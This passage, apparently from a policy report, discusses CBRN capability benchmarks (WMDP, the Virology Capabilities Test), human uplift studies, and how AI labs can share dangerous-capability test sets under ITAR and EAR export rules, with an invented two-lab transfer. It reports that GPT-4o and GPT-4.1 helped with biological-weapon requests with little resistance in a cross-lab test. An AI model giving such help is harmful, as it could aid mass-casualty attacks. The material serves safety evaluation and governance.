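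- A component question tests one part of a larger task without explaining how to combine the parts.

At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. In a separate review, experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the consortium immediately removed it. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts then judged each question in those subjects. Finally, the consortium made its own assessment of the set under the ITAR and the EAR with the help of outside lawyers. That assessment is not a ruling from DDTC or BIS.

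The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project, gives both reasons for the filtering in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. It says that reviewers excluded especially hazardous questions and that the team followed export control law with advice from counsel. The announcement lists 4,157 questions, apparently for an earlier release. A team can drop questions for many reasons, so the difference of 489 from the later total is not a count of controlled questions.

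The filtering affected some subjects more than others. The consortium used published research and history to cover the early stages of a biological attack, but it held back additional questions about releasing a potential pandemic pathogen. A model's score is therefore less informative about the release stage than about the earlier ones.

### How labs used WMDP in 2026

Labs still use WMDP, mainly to compare models. In 2026, Reflection ran WMDP's 408 chemistry questions on its Beam model and several other open-weight models. Beam scored 62.4 percent, and the others ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

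Reflection compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely letter as the model's answer. With this method, a model cannot lower its score by refusing, and the test produces no written answer that might be controlled.

Reflection AI also noted that making a model choose between four options does not show whether it would give dangerous help in a conversation or could combine its knowledge in a task with several steps. The company concluded that a high score does not by itself show that a model can help make chemical weapons.

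Amazon used both the biology and the chemistry questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored about 82 percent on biology and 71 percent on chemistry. An older model, Nova 1.0 Pro, had also scored 82 percent on biology. Someone who saw only that result might think the newer model was no more capable in biology.

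Harder tests suggest that Nova 2.0 Lite improved on Nova 1.0 Pro in practical knowledge, though WMDP did not show it. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49 percent on finding the error in a laboratory protocol, compared with 34 percent for Nova 1.0 Pro. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), it scored 29 percent, almost double the older model's 15 percent.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT, the virologists' test of laboratory know-how, is restricted. In the version that Reflection used, the model is given four to ten statements and earns credit only if it selects every correct one and no others, which makes the test harder to pass by guessing than WMDP.

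Krishna and colleagues report that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on average. Reflection used a July 2026 version with 279 questions, but ran only the 107 that do not require an image. Beam scored 52 percent on these, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. Amazon and Reflection used different questions, so their scores cannot show whether Beam answers virology questions better than Nova 2.0 Lite.

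Although the VCT is restricted, it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to Reflection. It asks about practical laboratory work, which makes it closer than WMDP to the knowledge that labs worry about, but it is still a proxy for that knowledge.

The VCT could be harder to share than WMDP because it is restricted, so it lacks the protection that publication gives WMDP under the EAR. A lab that receives a restricted test should ask whether anyone has classified it for export control before giving it to a mixed-nationality team.

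Keeping a test private also has a scientific advantage, because a high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorization. But outsiders cannot check the quality of a private test. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists an unpublished set of troubleshooting questions from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific among the biology tests that developers have used. Readers of the resulting score have to trust the firm and the developer.

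Even a very good knowledge test may not predict how a model performs on a longer task. Beam tied for third among 13 models on the VCT but came eleventh on a DNA-design task that required software tools. The task had only ten targets, so the ranking is uncertain. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe how SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes many of these tests, has moved from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities". To answer the second question, evaluators need to study people using the model.

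### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the evaluation firm Nemesys Insights published one of the largest such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked people without expert knowledge to write attack plans in all four CBRN domains. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable participants.

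They divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- A control group wrote plans using the internet through an ordinary search engine.
- A treatment group wrote plans with the model.
- A crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second.

The researchers could therefore measure two kinds of help. They compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model, to see whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch. They also compared the crossover group's first and second drafts, to see whether it helped people improve a plan they already had.

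Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security scored each plan. They rated how accurate and complete each stage was and how likely it was to succeed. If their scores were far apart, another expert joined them.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for "material uplift". The improvement on a measure had to be statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures at once, and it had to be at least a tenth of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

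| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance that a plan would deliver the weapon or material | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The model often gave expert-level chemistry instruction without producing material uplift, perhaps because participants could find similar help online. The uplift figures are therefore more useful than the expert-level ratings for deciding whether to release a model.

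The model may have helped even where the last column has a "no". In the chemical domain, it improved the non-scientific parts of plans that people had already written, but not by enough on both comparisons to meet the standard. Each group had only 35 to 49 people per domain, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

The study's second test compared the plans' estimated chances of success with the record of real plots. This test is weaker evidence than the finding of material uplift, which does not depend on the thresholds the researchers set. Only 3 of 42 known radiological plots had led to the use of a weapon, so the researchers set the threshold for delivery at 7 percent. For chemical weapons, they set it at 55 percent. The chemical plans, at 11 percent, fell below that threshold but would have passed the radiological one.

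Amazon added training data and content filters to address the radiological problem, and the model was below the thresholds in a repeat test. Krishna and colleagues appear to describe the same study in their report on Nova 2.0 Lite, though they give the number of participants as nearly 800. If so, Amazon found the uplift in a domain that its automated benchmarks did not test, and a lab relying on those benchmarks alone would have missed it.

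### The limits on people and information in the study

Participants in the chemical and biological domains needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The registration survey asked about citizenship, but the eligibility rules did not exclude foreign participants.

The study started with ordinary public tools, but it may have produced controlled information. Participants had 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses, any of which could have included an unpublished production method. The plans, which the experts had to read, could have included one too. A lab that copies this design therefore needs to check who can read the conversations and plans, just as it would for a red-team exercise.

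One grading instruction reduces the problem. The researchers told experts to give their best estimates and not to supply missing details or explain which steps were wrong. The score sheets should therefore contain numbers instead of corrected procedures, so an American lab could share them much more freely than the plans. The instruction also helps avoid the question of whether an expert's corrections are a defense service. Gupta and colleagues do not present it as an export control measure, but other labs could use it as one.

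### What the smaller studies add

Most uplift studies are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

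Study results conflict. Gupta and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that participants in Anthropic's trial did about 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4. Another study found that novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with a model's help. But a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure. Models may help people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

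Reflection's trial shows how leaving out sensitive material can affect a human study. Reflection gave ten people Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and asked them all to write a laboratory plan. An expert graded the plans using the rubric with the missing items. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56.

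The trial cannot support Reflection's firm conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices. No participant worked with only the internet, so the trial compared the two models with each other and not with ordinary tools. The rubric gave participants no credit for getting the omitted items right. The single strong plan among ten may also be a warning rather than an outlier to discount.

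### What a proxy score implies

Li and colleagues argue that a low WMDP score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. The second claim is well supported. A model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them.

Amazon's earlier tests also support it. Nova Premier scored 84 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Nemesys then gave the model 120 biology prompts, none of which appeared word for word in WMDP. The model answered 78 directly. Experts gave these answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's danger threshold for biology.

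The claim about low scores depends on how closely the proxy knowledge tracks the knowledge the consortium left out. The Center for AI Safety offers some evidence from "unlearning", a technique for removing knowledge from a model. When researchers used it on the public topics, the model also did worse on hazardous questions they had kept private. In one model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, close to random guessing.

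That result shows that the two kinds of knowledge are close enough for one technique to remove both. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary model with a low score lacks the hazardous knowledge. The technique was not very precise and also removed introductory virology. A technique this broad could remove both kinds of knowledge even if neither was a good predictor of the other.

As models improve, a proxy score also becomes less informative. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 can give dangerous help. Of those 20, 18 get a high proxy score, as do 24 of the other 80. A model with a high score then has a 43 percent chance of being dangerous (18 in 42), while a model with a low score has about a 3 percent chance (2 in 58). The test is useful, especially when the score is low.

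Now suppose that models' general biology knowledge improves until all 20 dangerous models and 76 of the other 80 get high scores. A model with a high score then has a 20 in 96 chance of being dangerous, or about 21 percent, compared with the 20 percent the lab would have estimated without running the test. Many current models are approaching this situation on WMDP's biology questions.

The legal filter also skews which questions remain. Under the EAR's "required" test, the lab may have to remove questions about steps specific to a dangerous organism, while it can keep questions about steps that harmless organisms share. The lab may therefore lose the questions that best distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely good at biology.

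In another invented example, a lab writes 100 unpublished questions about producing a listed pathogen. Its lawyers find controlled information in 10 of them, and the lab removes those 10 before a mixed-nationality team runs the test.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 uncontrolled questions | 72 correct (80%) | 72 correct (80%) |
| 10 removed questions | 1 correct | 9 correct |
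| All 100 questions | 73 correct | 81 correct |

Both models score 80 percent on the filtered test, so the lab would treat them alike. But Model B correctly answers almost all of the questions that the lab removed. Even on the full test, the models' scores differ by only eight points, because 90 of the 100 questions are ordinary. A lab that can legally run the 10 sensitive questions should report the score on them separately.

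Real models may rarely differ this much, because a model that knows the specialized steps will usually know more of the ordinary ones too. Nobody outside the labs can say how often the filter hides a large difference, because that would require comparing the same models on the questions the filter kept and the ones it removed. A lab with a U.S.-person team could make that comparison and publish only the scores.

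### Whether proxies and government testing are enough

Critics argue that a test made only of uncontrolled questions can give false reassurance. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that incomplete evaluations could lead labs to release models with undetected dangerous abilities. Jiang and colleagues add that WMDP's harmless multiple-choice questions cannot directly test whether a model would refuse a dangerous request. A model that refuses such requests could score higher on WMDP than one that helps anyone who asks.

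Defenders of proxy tests can reply that restricted tests also have gaps. Li and colleagues point out that private tests often cover only a few specific routes to a weapon, so a low score does not rule out danger from other routes. A public test with thousands of questions covers more material, and many more researchers can check it. The lab can then leave the most sensitive questions to government experts, as Anthropic did with classified nuclear testing.

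This division of work is sensible if the government does its share of the testing. An American agency with cleared staff can test a model on controlled biological information without an export. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute could also help, once DDTC had authorized any transfer of ITAR data. But a lab cannot assume that the U.S. government's voluntary pre-release reviews will cover every chemical and biological subject the lab left out of its own tests.

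The agency also has to tell the lab enough to fix a problem. A pass or fail result would usually be uncontrolled, but the engineers may need the transcript, which only a restricted team could read. Proxy tests and government testing can therefore reduce how much controlled information a lab handles, but they may not eliminate it.

Testing only with uncontrolled information is probably enough for a model that scores poorly on several broad proxy tests. The case for it is much weaker when a model matches experts on practical virology, because its high scores leave the most important question unanswered. The lab should then add a small restricted test, run by its own U.S.-person team or by the government, while foreign colleagues continue to work on the uncontrolled test questions. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to do this before release, since they cannot recall the weights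 if a later test finds something the proxies missed.

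## Sending evaluation data from one lab to another

A lab that has built a good CBRN test may want to know how another company's model performs on it, and that company may want to know too. The lab can publish the test, send all or part of it under a contract, or send only the results. It can also give the questions to an outside evaluator or a government body that tests both models.

A Just Security article criticizes applying the ITAR and the EAR to chatbots because the rules were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A dataset that one lab sends to another fits that description well, since both labs can find out what is in the file and who will open it. The rules become harder to apply when the second lab runs the questions and its model generates new text.

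### Forms of transfer

| Form | What reaches the other lab | Export risk that remains | What the labs lose scientifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Questions, answers and rubrics | ITAR technical data may stay controlled if nobody approved the release | Developers may train on the answers, so later scores mean less |
| Full dataset under contract | The same material, on agreed terms | Each reader's nationality and location | Little, though outsiders cannot check the questions |
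| Redacted set | The items left after review | A reviewer may have missed something | Often the questions most specific to dangerous items |
| Scores and methods only | Results and a description of the test | Very little, unless someone quotes a question or reply | The other lab cannot rerun the test or check the grading |
| Third party holds the questions | Scores, plus any prompts its servers record | The evaluator's staff, and anyone who can open those records | Neither lab can fully examine the questions |
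| Government intermediary | Usually a result or summary | Little with a U.S. agency; a foreign agency is a foreign person | The lab may learn too little to fix its model |

Redaction can also change the questions that remain. In its reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. That shows readers what kind of question the lab asked. But if a lab removes virus names from every question, some will become harder or impossible to answer, so scores on the redacted set will not be comparable with scores on the original.

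### The 2025 joint evaluation

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, without exchanging a test set. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, an interface that lets outside software query a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to avoid interfering with the tests.

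CBRN weapons were only a small part of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. OpenAI tested whether Claude followed the right instructions when they conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed, but none of these tests measured CBRN capability. Anthropic's tests included requests for help with biological weapons, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with little resistance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. This shows the models were willing to help. Testing whether their help would have worked would have required expert graders and an answer key, which is the material most likely to be export-controlled.

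In a CBRN version of this exercise, a lab querying a model through an API would send its prompts to the company that hosts the model, and the replies would be generated on that company's servers. If a prompt contained unpublished production details for a listed pathogen, the host's engineers might be able to read them in the logs. The host would have to restrict those logs to people who are allowed to receive the information, or agree not to keep them.

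The results also show that a lab can miss grading errors if it receives only scores. On a jailbreak test with 60 questions, each in about 20 variations, Claude appeared to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure.

Another test replayed conversations that red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's models. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because the conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A shared set of CBRN red-team prompts would have the same bias if its writers had developed it against only one company's model.

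### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a standing agreement to exchange safety information. Before they signed it, the Forum had helped researchers at other firms learn about jailbreaks published by Anthropic and threats reported by OpenAI, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Frontier Model Forum members may use what they receive only for listed purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including model evaluation and safety-related model development. The latter can involve generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model.

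These two purposes conflict when the shared information is a test. If a lab trains its model to refuse questions resembling a benchmark's, the model's next score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how it handles other dangerous questions. A lab that shares a test through the Forum should therefore add its own term against training on the test.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update is the clearest public sign that evaluation data move through this channel. The Forum used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use biological and cyber prompts, including evaluation datasets. It did not report whether the datasets contain controlled information or whether any member had given another its full CBRN question set.

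Membership in the Frontier Model Forum does not solve the export problem. Google DeepMind, which takes part in the exchange, has its headquarters in London, and all the members can employ foreign persons. The Forum describes legal protections for intellectual property and antitrust compliance, but its public accounts of the agreement do not mention export control, and neither do any of the titles on its *Publications* list, which runs to July 31, 2026. The full agreement may cover the subject, but it is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell how members would enforce its terms.

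The Forum also works on common methods, which are easier to share than answer keys. Its biology group aims to develop shared approaches to threat models, evaluations and risk thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) explains that some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, so an English-only test may understate what a model can provide. Following its advice on testing in several languages could create more exports, because a translator has to read the whole question and the best translator may be a foreign person.

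The Forum's hazard rules and export law also differ in how long restrictions last. The Forum's reporting tiers allow wider sharing of a specific model weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A transcript containing ITAR technical data is still export-controlled after 12 months, even if the model that generated it no longer exists.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

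An outside evaluator can give two labs comparable results without either lab sharing its questions with the other. SecureBio has several private biology tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which Mueller and Donoughe describe. With a test like this, each lab gives the evaluator access to its model and receives a score. SecureBio shares its Virology Capabilities Test more widely. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can get the dataset, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

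The evaluator has to check the nationality of its own staff, and API logs pose the same problem as in the joint evaluation. If the labs rely on one evaluator, a flawed question affects every lab's result in the same way, and the labs may not know enough about the test to notice.

The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could act as an intermediary for material that a private evaluator with foreign staff could not hold. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane asked the government to have CAISI work with groups such as the Forum to share technical information. He also wanted an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, for sensitive data that companies voluntarily give CAISI. The act already protects trade secrets, but a lab may not want to rely on an official to apply that exemption correctly to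 an answer key.

Another reason for labs to be careful about what they give CAISI is that a worrying transcript goes to the department that can restrict the model. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June order restricting Anthropic's models came from the government's evaluation of their risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

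That connection may benefit the public, since a government that learns of a serious danger should be able to act. But it makes CAISI a less attractive place for labs to exchange early, uncertain findings. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties or legal liability.

ITAR-controlled items would need authorization both to go to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and to go on from there to a second lab's London office, even though the institute has no role in enforcing American export law.

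### Tiered access

A lab can also give the same recipient different access to different items. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for newly created pathogen data that developers might use to train biological AI models. Doni Bloomfield also co-wrote the proposal for an export safe harbor.

The system has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains. Access controls tighten at each level, starting with managed access at level 1 and moving through accredited identity and approval of the specific use to screening in advance. The data holder also keeps access logs and watches for unusual activity, such as a sudden large download.

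For the top two levels, they recommend trusted research environments. Researchers bring their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records, but such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs.

For a CBRN test, the questions would stay in the secure system and the second lab's model would answer them there. A foreign engineer could then receive the scores without a license, though letting her read a controlled question on a screen would still be an export.

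Few companies would put an unreleased model on a competitor's server, so the labs might need a neutral host. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from a system's administrators, might reassure both labs. But Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues caution that durably hiding sensitive data throughout the research process "may be very difficult or impossible".

These levels also cannot replace export classification. All the data types in levels 1 to 4 concern viruses, so an unpublished method for producing a listed bacterial toxin would fall into level 0 and have no restrictions, although the EAR might control it. The levels do not cover chemical weapons. They rank data by what a model could learn from it, whereas export restrictions also depend on the reader's nationality. A lab that borrows the system should give each item two labels, one for who may legally read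 it and one for how securely to store it.

Their advice on running such a system is easier to apply to AI labs. They recommend objective rules, decisions by a fixed deadline and appeals to a neutral arbiter. Two labs could follow it by naming an outside export lawyer in their contract to settle disagreements about an item within a week.

### An invented transfer of 400 items

In this invented example, Alder, an American lab, has a private test with 280 biological and 120 chemical items. Each item has a question, an answer and a rubric. Birch, another American lab, wants to run the test on a model it has already released.

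Fifteen Birch employees would work on the test. Those in Seattle are eight U.S. persons, a Canadian, an Indian and a Singaporean, and those in London are three British citizens and a South African. None of the foreign employees has ever held another citizenship or has permanent residency elsewhere. The test has no nuclear or radiological items, so the labs do not need to check for Restricted Data or civil nuclear technology.

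Alder's reviewers are all U.S. persons. They sort the items in four steps:

| After this check | Uncontrolled | EAR-controlled | ITAR-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each item with the control lists | 250 | 110 | 40 |
| Search for published sources | 344 | 40 | 16 |
| Look for better sources for the ITAR items | 348 | 40 | 12 |
| Read the rubrics for unpublished additions | 340 | 48 | 12 |

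The first check leaves 250 items that match no entry, mostly because they test general science. Some of the unpublished items may be EAR99, but none of the fifteen employees would need a license to see them.

The reviewers then look for published sources that contain the whole answer. They find such sources for 70 of the EAR items and 24 of the ITAR items. Six of the 16 remaining ITAR items rely on web pages, which may not count as public domain. A librarian finds the same information in journals for four of the six. Experts have added unpublished tips about listed organisms to eight rubrics, so the reviewers move those items from the uncontrolled group to the EAR group.

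Two biosecurity experts separately review the 340 uncontrolled items and flag 30 as hazardous. Export law does not stop Alder from sending these 30 to anyone at Birch, but Alder limits access to them by contract.

Birch also needs to check the labels, because it could be responsible for an unauthorized export if it shows a controlled item to one of its foreign employees. Its U.S.-person reviewers check a random sample of 40 of the 340 items that Alder marked uncontrolled and agree with every label. This is reassuring, but if 23 of the 340 labels were wrong, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. So Birch also reviews every item that contains a laboratory procedure.

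The labs then decide who can read each group:

| Group | Items | Readers at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 310 | All fifteen employees |
| Uncontrolled but hazardous | 30 | Six named graders, of any nationality |
| EAR-controlled | 48 | Everyone except the Singaporean; the South African only after screening |
| ITAR-controlled | 12 | Four named U.S. persons in Seattle |

Alder has confirmed that the technology in the EAR group needs no license for Australia Group countries, which include Canada, India and the United Kingdom. The South African, a regular employee in London, can read these items after he signs a nondisclosure agreement and passes the screening that the EAR allow for staff outside the United States. His Singaporean colleague in Seattle cannot use that option. Birch applies to BIS for a license for her but expects to wait about two months for an answer, so it starts the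 test without her.

The Canadian employee maintains Birch's storage system, so Alder encrypts the 12 ITAR items and gives the key only to the four named readers. The employee can still maintain the server but can't open the file.

Birch runs the test on servers in the United States. For 220 multiple-choice questions, all of them uncontrolled, it saves only the letter the model chose. The model writes full replies to the other 180 questions, and only U.S. persons can open those replies until the reviewers finish.

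Of those 180 replies, 120 answer uncontrolled questions. The reviewers clear 113 of them, move five to the EAR group because they contain unpublished production details, and move two to the ITAR group. The 60 replies to controlled questions keep their questions' restrictions. Some are probably too vague to be controlled, but nobody needs to share them, so Birch does not check. Birch ends up with 333 uncontrolled replies, 53 under the EAR and 14 under the ITAR.

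The London graders enter only scores. If they wrote comments containing listed technology and sent them to Seattle, Birch might need a British export license.

Birch sends Alder a separate score for each group of items, because the 12 ITAR items would hardly affect the total.

The contract contains these terms:

- Birch uses the items only for safety testing and does not train a model on them or on material derived from them.
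- Birch gives access only to the people on an attached list and tells Alder before adding anyone.
- Birch keeps controlled items on named U.S. servers and does not send them to contractors or other companies.
- Birch's reports do not quote the items.
- Each lab tells the other about a suspected disclosure within one day, and the lab that made the disclosure prepares any report to the government.
- Birch deletes the items after 90 days and confirms this in writing.

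These promises do not authorize an export, though they may help Alder show that it was careful if Birch breaks them.

Alder keeps a register that gives each item's classification, published source, reviewer and date of review. Birch keeps its list of readers, evidence of their status, the South African's screening record, the license application and a log of who opened each file. It also records the model version and the reviewers' decisions on the replies.

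Both labs keep the contract and a digital fingerprint of every file they exchanged. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. After Birch has deleted the questions, it can use the fingerprint to show which version it received. The labs keep all these records for at least five years, the period the EAR set for the London screening records.

In this example, all fifteen employees can legally read 340 of the 400 items, and the London office is excluded from only 12. A test written mainly by weapons specialists could have a much larger share of controlled items, and the labs might then prefer to leave the questions with a U.S. agency.

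### Limits other than export law

A lab may cite export control when refusing to send data, even though its real concern is commercial. The other lab can ask which control-list entry covers the item. A lab that has classified the item should be able to name the entry, such as 1E001 or a paragraph of Category XIV. If it cannot, it may not have finished the classification, or it may have another reason for refusing.

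Imagining a different recipient can help the lab identify that reason. If the lab would send the file to a U.S. citizen but not to a Canadian doing the same job, the problem is probably export law. If it would send the file to a university but not to a competitor, the problem is more likely trade secrecy or antitrust law.

Trade secrecy protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep private. The owner can share it, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. Export restrictions still apply if the owner consents to sharing, and a lab that has a BIS license still needs the owner's permission to use a test.

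Antitrust law restricts agreements that harm competition. Two labs that compare safety scores for models already on sale probably face little risk. The risk is greater if they discuss prices or future release dates, or agree that neither will release a model before a certain date. Antitrust law applies whether or not everyone in the meeting is American. The labs can reduce the risk by limiting the exchange to safety staff and having a third party collect sensitive results.

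Contamination, which occurs when a model trains on the test questions, is a scientific problem. A lab worried only about contamination might be willing to release a test after retiring it, but an export restriction would still apply.

Alder could check for contamination by writing 50 more items of similar difficulty and keeping them private. If Birch's next model did much better on the items Birch had received than on the new ones, Alder would have reason to ask what was in the training data.
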